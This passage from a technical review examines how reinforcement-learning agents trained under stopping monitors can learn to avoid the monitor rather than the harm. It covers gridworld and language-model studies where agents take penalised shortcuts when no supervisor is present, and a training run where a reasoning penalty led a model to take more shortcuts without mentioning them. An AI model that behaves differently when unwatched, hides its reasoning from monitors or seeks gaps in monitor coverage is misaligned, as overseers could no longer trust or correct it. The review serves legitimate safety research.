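These calculations treat the monitor's error rate as fixed, but it can change as the agent learns. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model on coding problems whose scoring had a loophole. A monitor penalised answers it flagged as exploiting the loophole, but in most training runs the model learned to exploit it anyway. The researchers also simulated monitors with random errors that were right 70% or 90% of the time. These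 worked at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

Wong and colleagues explain that random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. Even with the 90% monitor's mistakes, they estimate a higher expected reward for trying to solve the problem (about 1.25) than for exploiting the loophole (0.8). They also found that frequent or large penalties could encourage evasion, because the monitor's signal then dominated the reward. These monitors penalised finished answers and did not stop runs, but the incentive is the same as on route C.

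Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, likewise warn that using a monitor's output as a reward can teach a model to evade the monitor. They instead use the monitor to decide which part of the model stores a behaviour during training, so that developers can remove the behaviour later.

### When both kinds of avoidance give the same behaviour

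One reply to the argument is that a good enough monitor makes the distinction unimportant. If the monitor stops all the runs that would end in harm and no others, on every route, then any way of avoiding stops also avoids harm. In the example, B would be worth 9.44, A 8.5 and C 8.1. The agent would take B, the monitor would stop the 2% of runs that were about to end in harm, and nobody would be hurt. Developers who kept such a monitor in place would have little reason to ask whether the agent was avoiding harm or avoiding being stopped.

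The reply can also apply after the monitor is gone. The guarantee for SAILR, the method that penalises interventions, covers a policy that runs without its monitor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* notes that some monitors depend on resources available only during training, such as planning that takes too much computing power for everyday use. But the guarantee requires a monitor that judges every action in every safe state, and the proof assumes that harm ends all further reward. A route like C violates both conditions, because it is unmonitored and its harmful runs receive as much reward as its harmless ones.

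The reply is also right that an agent can learn directly about harm that lowers its reward. If the log recorded the damage on C, the learner would value C at 7 and choose A without any monitor. But it would learn this by doing damage. In ten runs on C, the chance of at least one harmful run is about 65%.

The reply therefore limits the argument to systems whose monitors leave gaps that their rewards don't make up for. Whether a particular system fits that description depends on what its monitor covers and what its reward includes.

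### Supervised gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small tasks in which the reward can differ from a performance score that the agent never sees. The agent moves one square per step, loses 1 point each step and gets 50 points for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. They trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Rainbow is an extended form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and A2C is a policy-gradient method that also learns a value estimate.

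In the off-switch task, the way to the goal leads through a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted. An interrupted agent stays there until the episode ends, losing a point per step. The agent can also take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. The performance score counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the detour lowers it. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, as the theory of interruptions predicts. Rainbow's result depended on logging the action taken during an interruption instead of the one the agent had proposed.

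The absent-supervisor task is closer to route C. A short path to the goal crosses a marked square, and a longer path goes around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for crossing the square only if the supervisor is present, but the performance score deducts 30 points either way. Both algorithms learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

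Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections as one remedy, so that the agent always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. If the short path saved six steps, unannounced inspections in more than one in five episodes would give the longer path a higher expected return, because 0.2 × 30 = 6. This works only if the agent can't tell which episodes the supervisor will inspect.

The island task is a useful comparison because its danger affects the reward directly. The agent has to reach the goal without stepping into water, which breaks the robot and ends the episode. Both algorithms solved the task, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

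The absent-supervisor result supports the third premise, that an agent will favour avoiding stops over avoiding harm where stops and harm don't coincide. It doesn't show how common such mismatches are, because the researchers built one into the task, and an agent that maximises its reward is bound to fail. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks can seem unfair to the agent, but they chose them because they expect real rewards to be misspecified too.

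### The same tasks with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the tasks with language models that received the grid as text and chose one move at a time. They first tested four models that had not been trained on the tasks. The prompts contained the grid and the possible moves but no goal, reward or safety rule. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps.

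The table gives the average scores in the absent-supervisor task. The observed score includes the 30-point penalty for crossing the marked square only when the supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. Dividing the difference between the two scores by 30 therefore gives the approximate share of episodes where the model crossed the square unsupervised.

| Model | Observed score | Hidden score | Unsupervised crossings |
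|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 45% |

The models crossed the square in nearly all of the episodes where the supervisor was absent, which were about half of the total. But they also preferred the short path when the supervisor was present. The prompt didn't mention a penalty, so they had no way of knowing that the square mattered. These scores show that the models took an obvious shortcut, not that they had learned to avoid supervision.

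Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward using GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. Before training, the models scored very poorly and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden scores. Training raised the observed scores of the two smallest models but left their hidden scores near zero. With seven billion parameters, two of three training runs reached observed scores of about 25 and hidden scores of about 10, and the third stalled. The largest model reached an observed score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

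In the successful runs of the two larger models, the difference is 15 points, as expected if they crossed the square in every unsupervised episode. But their observed scores suggest that they behaved differently under supervision. A model that always takes the short path incurs the penalty in half of its episodes, which lowers its observed score by 15. The maximum is about 40, so the seven-billion-parameter model, which scored 25, probably crossed the square in every episode. The largest model reached 40, which is possible only if it seldom crossed the square under supervision. Like A2C and Rainbow, it had apparently learned to avoid the penalty rather than the square. This inference is tentative because the scores are rounded and the largest model hadn't finished training.

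Çağatan and Zhao explain the failures differently. They think the models were so good at heading for the goal that they settled on the short path before trying the longer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the models a longer history or more precise credit for individual steps.

A good score on the off-switch task can be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.27, about the maximum, which would normally mean that it was indifferent to interruptions. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked onto the square, and when the interruption came, it concluded that it had picked up the item.

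The island task complicates the claim that agents learn directly about harm that lowers their reward. The four untrained models almost solved it, but the smaller models learned during training to walk into the water. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that these models mistook water for the goal because both end the episode. A short episode that ended in the water also lost fewer points than a long one spent wandering, so training reinforced the mistake. The same incentive led Kobayashi's robot to overload its motors. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one training run, but not in others.

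### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a language-model training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Episodes continued after the penalty, so the learner lost no experience. But the model's reasoning resembled the monitored part of the two-route example. The penalty reduced the shortcuts that appeared in the reasoning, while more of the remaining shortcuts went unmentioned.

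Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. The drop in open discussion therefore doesn't mean the model took fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, but there were only two runs, and the one with the penalty was small and not part of any production model.

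The related study *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can widen the difference between a language model's behaviour with and without oversight. The researchers had first trained certain traits into the model, and a control model without those traits mostly did not show this effect.

### Experiments that could separate the two

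To find out whether an agent has learned to avoid harm or to avoid monitored situations, researchers have to vary the danger and the monitoring independently. The table lists four ways to do this and what result to expect from each if the agent had learned only one of the two.

| Test | Caution follows the danger | Caution follows the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the monitor's boundary and leave the danger in place | The agent still keeps away from the danger | The agent goes up to the new boundary |
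| Move the danger and leave the boundary in place | The agent keeps away from the new danger | The agent behaves as before |
| Switch the monitor off and let the agent see that it is off | The agent still avoids the danger | The agent enters the dangerous area |
| Vary how much of route C the monitor covers | The agent avoids C at every level | The agent takes C until coverage passes about 56% |

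Suppose a robot works 10 metres from a ledge, and a monitor stops it at a line painted at 8 metres. In a simulator, researchers could leave the ledge in place and move both the line and the point where the monitor stops the robot to 12 metres. If the robot then drives over the ledge, it was using the line to decide where to stop. Moving the line closer, to 5 metres, would reveal much less, because even a robot that knows about the ledge has a reason to avoid being stopped by the monitor.

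The robot must also be able to observe the change, for example by seeing the painted line. Otherwise it will behave as before, whichever lesson it has learned. Researchers could instead continue training with the new boundary and watch whether the robot's behaviour shifts with it, but they would then have to keep the simulated harm out of the reward, or the robot would learn about the ledge from falling.

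Training also needs enough variety. In another of the gridworlds, Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then tested them with the bridge moved by one square. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight into the lava. They had practised on only one layout, so they may have learned a fixed sequence of moves instead of what lava looks like. Such an agent would fail the second test in the table even if it had learned nothing about a monitor. Researchers could reduce this problem by varying the positions of the danger and the boundary during training, while keeping the two together until the test.

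Switching the monitor off is the simplest test, but researchers also need to measure harm separately. An agent that has settled on route C takes it whether the monitor is on or off. It triggers no stops, yet it does damage in one run in ten in both conditions. A researcher who compared only its choices or its number of stops would wrongly conclude that it had passed the test.

A failure with the monitor off also has two possible explanations. The robot teams that collided after losing their safety filter may have relied on it, or they may never have learned what to do when close to a collision. Researchers could let the agent practice in simulation past the point where episodes were stopped, without rewards that teach it which areas to avoid, and then repeat the test. If it still enters the dangerous area but handles it better, lack of practice explains only part of the failure. The agent's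 decision to enter is more informative than what it does there.

Some systems are not designed to pass this test. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with a safety filter and keeps the filter on when they are in use. The robots learn to avoid unnecessary overrides, which is enough for this use as long as the filter is reliable.

Varying the coverage of route C is useful because the example predicts the level at which the agent's choice should change. If the agent abandons C only when coverage passes about 56%, it is responding to the stops. As a second check, researchers can keep coverage at 50% and vary the penalty, in which case the choice should change at a penalty of about 1. In a real task, they would first have to estimate the rewards on each route to calculate these thresholds.

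Researchers can also read a language model's reasoning, which is how Çağatan and Zhao discovered that a model had misread the interruption square. But if training has penalised what the model writes in its reasoning, as in Google's run, the reasoning may no longer mention the monitor or the danger even when they affect what the model does.

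## Training methods that replace the hard stop

Because a run ends when the monitor stops it, the learner has no data on what would have followed and may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the danger. Researchers have tried letting the run continue while giving later reward less weight, having the learner infer the monitor's rule from when it stops runs, and having a second controller take over.

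### Stops that grow with the violation

In a simulator, a run can continue after a violation because nothing real can break. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use this to train Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, under more than 60 limits on joint torque, foot force, collisions and similar quantities. The name stands for Constraints as Terminations. When the robot exceeds a limit, the program calculates a stop probability δ but doesn't end the run. Instead, it reduces the learning target:

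y = (1 − δ) × (r + γV(s′))

This is the average target the learner would get if the program ended the run with probability δ. Using the average makes training less noisy than random stops would, and the learner still collects data from after the violation.

For each limit, the program calculates

δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

where p is the highest stop probability allowed for that limit and the fraction can't exceed 1. If the robot exceeds several limits at once, the program uses the largest δ. Suppose a joint applies a torque of 3.5 newton metres when the limit is 3, the largest recent violation was 2, and p is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.5/2, or about 6%. The largest recent violation is a moving average, so it shrinks as the robot improves. If it falls to 0.5, the same torque gives a δ of 25%, although it is no more dangerous than before.

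Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions and foot forces. For the other limits, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore at first and has to follow the limits more strictly later.

Researchers still use this design. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies it to a spacecraft catching a tumbling object. The paper explains that dividing by the largest violation keeps limits measured on larger numerical scales from dominating, and that taking the largest δ lets developers add limits without retuning the others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out the drawback that breaking several limits at once is penalized no more than the worst violation alone.

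Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each.

| Method | Average reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| No further reward after any violation | 0 | not applicable |
| Graded stops with p = 1 for every limit | 0 | not applicable |
| Penalties in the policy update (an adaptation of the algorithm P3O) | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

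The method in the first row is modelled on the early termination of Sun and colleagues, which had worked well in simpler walking tasks. With dozens of limits, an untrained robot is always breaking at least one. Every target is then zero whatever the robot does, so the learner can't tell which actions would bring it back within the limits. With a δ between 0 and 1, it still can.

In the two-route example, this method would let runs continue through m and multiply the continuation value of 5.2 by 1 − δ. Route B would then be worth

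8 + 0.2 × (1 − δ) × 5.2

This is 9.04 when δ is 0 and 8 when δ is 1, so the method can produce the value without the monitor, the value with it, or anything in between. The learner prefers route B to route A, which is worth 8.5, as long as δ is below about 52%. An intermediate value is correct only if the monitor really stops runs with probability δ. Otherwise, δ adjusts how cautious the agent is.

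The method also requires rewards that are positive on balance. If the continuation value of m were −6, a δ of 0.5 would raise it to −3 and make the violation look better. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative.

Their tests on the real robot show that graded stops can also make an agent avoid difficult situations. The robot crossed four kinds of obstacle in 79% of attempts, but it climbed stairs sideways in only 42.5%, and often did not attempt the climb. The researchers also trained a version in which following the commanded speed was a limit instead of a source of reward, so staying still when told to move also counted as a violation. This version climbed the stairs sideways in 85% of attempts, but the share of time it spent above the torque limit there rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that it was more likely to explore unsafe behaviour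 to complete the task.

### Shorter horizons and virtual termination

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an agent trained in this way is optimising. They give each state and action a *continuation probability* α, which plays the same role as 1 − δ. The reward r becomes αr and the discount factor γ becomes γα, so the value of an action is

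Q(s, a) = αr + γα × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99. Without violations, its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If it violates a limit at every step and α is always 0.9, the value is

0.9 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.9 / 0.109 ≈ 8.3

A single violation at the first step would only reduce the value to 90. Constant violation reduces it much further because the probabilities multiply, and after seven steps less than half of the reward still counts. This is why the paper describes the method as shortening the agent's horizon.

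In the experiments, α = exp(−λ × total violation), where λ sets the strictness. When λ is 0.2, a total violation of about 0.53 gives an α of 0.9.

Milosevic and colleagues describe what the method optimises by imagining that each run is checked at a random moment, with later moments less likely in line with the discount factor. At every step up to that moment, the run "survives" with probability α. The agent maximises the expected reward at that moment, which counts only if the run has survived. Developers can also require a minimum probability of survival. In the example with constant violations, the probability of survival is 0.01 × 8.3, or about 8%.

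They also prove that adding a constant η to every reward adds η times the survival probability to this objective. Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed that adding a constant can make an agent that seeks the end of an episode avoid it instead. Here, developers can use this effect to control how cautious the agent is. In a test with some negative rewards, the researchers added a positive constant during training.

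#### A real ending and a virtual one

Many learning algorithms also penalize the agent for differing from a reference policy, which keeps its behaviour from changing too abruptly. Developers must decide whether this penalty continues after the agent fails to survive. If they treat the failure as a real ending, the agent makes no further decisions and the penalty stops. Under *virtual termination*, the agent keeps acting and the penalty continues, but later reward doesn't count.

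Suppose the charge is 0.05 per step and α is again 0.9 throughout. With a real ending, the charges add up to 0.05/0.109, or about 0.46. With virtual termination, they add up to 0.05/0.01 = 5, the same as for an agent that never violates a limit. A real ending therefore gives the agent a small incentive to violate limits, because that avoids future charges. The robot that drove to the ledge to escape its negative rewards had the same kind of incentive.

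The two treatments differ only in how they count what follows a violation. In the experiments, the simulator kept running after violations under both, so the learner received data on what happened next.

#### Results and limits

The main test used simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus the effort, and the limits covered walking speed, joint torque, force on the feet and muscle use. Without the limits, the best policy would be not to walk, so keeping within them was a large part of the task.

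Milosevic and colleagues compared virtual termination with a specialised method that adjusts the penalty for effort during training, scoring each gait on how closely it matched human walking. At its best point in training, virtual termination scored 75.9% with 18 muscles, 70.1% with 22 and 62.9% with 90, while the specialised method scored 75.8%, 69.3% and 64.6%. On the 90-muscle model, virtual termination reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the other method. Treating failures as real endings sometimes gave higher scores, but those scores varied more between runs. Each result comes from three training runs, and the researchers call the measure a coarse indicator of realism.

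The survival probability can't replace a limit on total violation. Suppose λ is 0.2 and every run under one policy has a total violation of 1. Its survival probability, ignoring discounting, is exp(−0.2), or about 82%. Under another policy, 82% of runs have no violation and 18% have a total violation of 1,000. This policy has the same survival probability, but its average violation is about 180 times as large. Milosevic and colleagues prove that survival probability doesn't determine total violation in general, and they identify special conditions under which it does. In one driving task that didn't meet those conditions, a version of their method either exceeded the violation limit or earned very little reward.

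This method can help with distorted values because the program stores the original rewards and violations and applies α only when it calculates a target. If runs continued through m, developers could set α to 1 and use the same records to estimate the value without the monitor. They could also compare several levels of strictness without collecting new data, as long as the records cover the actions being evaluated.

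Neither graded stops nor shorter horizons would keep the agent off route C, where nobody records the damage. With no recorded violation, α is 1 and the learner still values C at 9. Both methods are best suited to simulators that can measure the harmful quantity itself, such as the torque on a joint. On a real machine, letting the run continue could cause the harm that the hard stop was meant to prevent. Milosevic and colleagues say their method discourages violations but doesn't prohibit them, and they recommend combining it with a shield or something similar where certain actions must never occur.

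### Learning the monitor's rule from its stops

Developers need to measure violations to calculate δ or α, but sometimes they observe only the stops. A passenger in a self-driving car may end the ride after several uncomfortable manoeuvres without explaining which ones mattered. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* models this with a *termination Markov decision process*, in which each state and action has a hidden cost c. At every step, the probability of a stop depends on the costs accumulated so far:

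P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(accumulated cost − b)))

The number b represents the passenger's tolerance. If b is 4, the stop probability is about 2% at an accumulated cost of 0, 12% at 2, 50% at 4 and 88% at 6. The same state can therefore lead to a stop in one run but not in another. To account for this, the method adds the estimated accumulated cost to the agent's description of the state.

The learner doesn't observe the costs, so it looks for the values that make the recorded stops and continuations most likely. Steps without a stop provide information too. Suppose b is known to be 4 and the agent collects four coins that the passenger may or may not dislike. The chance of a stop at each later step is 50% if each coin costs 1, but 2% if coins cost nothing.

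- One stop is about 28 times as likely if the coins are costly (0.5 compared with 0.018).
- Five steps without a stop are about 29 times as likely if the coins are harmless (0.91 compared with 0.03).

A learner that used only the stops would miss half of this evidence.

Survival analysts use the same method to estimate a *hazard*, which is the probability that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. A patient who dies in the fifth month contributes four months of survival and one death, and a run that stops at its fifth step contributes four continuations and one stop. The stop is the event of interest here, unlike dropout in the clinic example, which hid that event. A run that reaches its time limit without a stop is censored.

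Once the learner has estimated the stop probability, it uses the probability of continuing as its discount factor:

Q(s, a, C) = r + (1 − P(stop)) × E[Q(s′, a′, C′)]

where C is the accumulated cost and C′ is its value after the next action. This is the value with the monitor. At m it adds nothing to an ordinary terminal flag, which already gives route B its correct value of 8. It helps more in tasks where the stop comes long after the behaviour that provoked it, because the estimated costs show the learner which earlier actions raised the risk.

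#### Tests with a simulated passenger

The researchers tested a policy-gradient version, TermPG, in a driving game where the agent earned reward by overtaking. In one test, collecting coins raised the chance of a stop. In another, five people labelled driving sequences that they would have ended because of continual discomfort. The researchers then trained a model on 512 of these stops to simulate the passenger. The table gives average rewards over five training runs.

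| Method | Coins | Model of human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Policy gradient with a memory of past steps | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Policy gradient with a fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG without the changing discount factor | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The learned costs and the changing discount factor both seem to help. But when humans end the episodes, TermPG's lead over a simple penalty is smaller than the variation between training runs. TermPG also took 67% longer to train than the ordinary method.

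The method estimates costs least accurately when a stop is almost certain. Its error bounds depend on how much the stop probability changes when the cost changes. By that measure, estimating a cost to the same accuracy takes about 25 times as many visits when the stop probability is 99% as when it is 50%. At m the probability is 100%, so the records show only that the cost is high. A fitted formula would still give a small chance of continuing from m, because its stop probability never reaches 100%. Developers who used that figure for inverse-probability weighting might think positivity held, but they would have no continuing runs to weight.

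#### A model of the monitor, not of the harm

TermPG is the method most likely to teach an agent to avoid monitored situations, because it is designed to predict stops. On route C, every harmful run that continues counts as evidence that the actions in it have a low cost. The algorithm also trains three cost networks and uses the lowest estimate, which favors actions whose cost is uncertain. This encourages the agent to explore but may also lead it to gaps in the monitor's coverage.

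Pronovost and colleagues propose measuring how much stops leave undecided by taking the largest difference in true reward between any two policies that trigger as few interventions as possible. Routes A and C never trigger a stop, and their true values are 8.5 and 7, so choosing between them on stops alone could lose 1.5 in true value. More stops on route B would not reduce this difference. A learned cost model might still help developers, who could check whether it assigns a low cost to something they know is dangerous.

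Later versions allow the run to continue after an intervention. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) extends the model to people who override an agent for short periods or gradually lose trust in it. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) has a person who stops the agent take over for a set number of steps, which incurs a penalty. It keeps the agent's policy fixed and aims to help the person decide when to step in. Training an agent on runs with such takeovers raises a further problem, because some of the recorded actions aren't the agent's own.

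### Handing control to a recovery policy

*SafeExplorer* trains walking robots in simulation with a recovery policy that takes over when the robot leaves a safe region. The region contains every posture close enough to standing upright, judged by height and tilt. The agent resumes control once the recovery policy returns the robot to the region. The region starts small and grows during training, so the agent gradually controls the robot in more difficult postures.

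#### Why mixed data mislead the update

Policy-gradient updates are derived on the assumption that the agent chose the recorded actions. Suppose that outside the safe region, stepping left and stepping right are equally good, and the agent would choose each with equal probability, but the recovery policy always steps left. Updates from the agent's own choices would cancel out on average. When every recorded step is to the left, the agent learns to step left more often after good returns and less often after bad ones, even though the direction made no difference.

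The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each recorded action by

(probability under the agent's policy) / (probability under the policy that acted)

If the recovery policy stepped left 80% of the time, a step left would have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a step right would have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. But a robot's actions are usually continuous quantities such as motor torques. The agent's policy spreads its probability over a range of torques and has a density at each one. A deterministic recovery policy always produces one exact torque, so it has no density to divide by and the weight is undefined.

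Even with a random recovery policy, weighting was unreliable. The weighted updates had up to 13 orders of magnitude more variance than updates from *SafeExplorer*'s method. Capping the weights kept training workable, but one of the simulated robots then earned 40% less reward.

#### The masked gradient

*SafeExplorer* avoids the weights by leaving the recovery policy's actions out of the update:

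gradient = E[ (sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over steps inside the safe region) × (return of the whole run) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to the recorded action, and ∇ measures how that probability changes with the policy's parameters. The probability of a complete run is a product of factors from the agent, the recovery policy and the environment. Only the agent's factors depend on its parameters, so the others disappear from the gradient. The result holds only if the recovery policy stays fixed and the takeover depends only on the state.

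The return still includes everything that happens during and after the recovery. If a step takes the robot out of the safe region and the robot then falls, the fall lowers the return for that step. Dropping the whole run, as some language-model developers do with overlong attempts, would lose this information.

The masked gradient is an unbiased estimate for the return with the recovery policy in place. The practical algorithm adds approximations from PPO and two other components. One sets the value at a takeover to the discounted value of the state where the agent resumes, much as ReBound does after a collision. The other trains the agent to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. A recovery policy at m would therefore give the agent actions to imitate there.

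#### The return without the recovery policy

Developers may also want to know what the agent would earn alone. *SafeExplorer* gives a bound on the difference:

|return alone − return with recovery| ≤ 2 × r_max × β / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step, positive or negative, and β is the discounted share of time that the agent would spend outside the safe region if nobody intervened. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1%, the returns can differ by at most 20. If β is 1%, the bound is 200, which says nothing because returns can only range from −100 to 100.

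Developers can't learn β from training, because the agent never acts alone outside the region. They can observe only how often the recovery policy is active. For Go1, a simulated four-legged robot, the policy was still active about 5% of the time at the end of training, so the bound is unlikely to be useful in that case.

#### Fewer falls, with a working recovery policy

The researchers compared *SafeExplorer* with ordinary PPO on three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each method. The table shows the average number of falls over all of training. The last row also includes falls from training the recovery policy, assuming that policy is used for only one agent.

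| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with *SafeExplorer* | 15.3 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Reduction including recovery training | 21.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |

*SafeExplorer* matched or exceeded PPO's reward on all three. The large reductions apply to developers who already have a recovery policy or can train one where falls are harmless.

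Methods that limit the average number of falls, without any recovery policy, are harder for *SafeExplorer* to beat. On Ant, one of them, CPO, fell 838 times, about as often as *SafeExplorer*, but earned less than half the reward (1,153 compared with 2,698). Counting the falls from recovery training, however, raises *SafeExplorer*'s total on Ant to roughly 19,000. On HalfCheetah, another of these methods fell only 9 times, but it also earned less reward than *SafeExplorer*. *SafeExplorer*'s advantage is clearest on Go1, where both methods fell more than 12,000 times.

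The recovery policy has to work reasonably well. On Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, but *SafeExplorer* still reached the target reward in all ten runs. Versions that didn't restrict imitation to successful recoveries reached it in at most two runs. On another robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the agent from learning the task. The researchers recommend testing how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

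*SafeExplorer* also tested its agents with the recovery policy switched off after training, much like the monitor-off test in the previous section. On Ant, the agent earned 3,124 and fell 90 times, while PPO's agent earned 299 and fell 939 times. The *SafeExplorer* agent had therefore learned to stay upright without help. On Go1, the agent earned less without the recovery policy than with it, so it still partly depended on being rescued. *SafeExplorer*'s agents also experienced some real falls in the simulator, which the learner recorded as failures, so they could learn about the harm itself as well as the boundary of the safe region.

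### The methods compared

The methods differ most in what happens to the robot during training. Graded stops and shorter horizons give the agent the most information about what follows a violation, but only because they let the run continue through the violation.

| Method | Value that the target estimates | Data it needs | Risk accepted during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | Value under a monitor that would stop each run with probability δ | The size of every violation, and runs that continue afterwards | Every violation and any harm that follows |
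| Stochastic decision horizons | Value when reward counts only while the run survives, with probability α per step | Original rewards and violations, and runs that continue afterwards | Every violation and any harm that follows |
| Termination Markov decision process | Value with the monitor in place | Many runs with and without stops, and stop probabilities well away from 0 and 1 | Harm that the monitor misses, including in gaps that the agent finds |
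| *SafeExplorer* | Value with the recovery policy in place | A fixed recovery policy that usually works, a defined safe region and the outcome of each recovery | Falls when a recovery fails, and falls while training the recovery policy |
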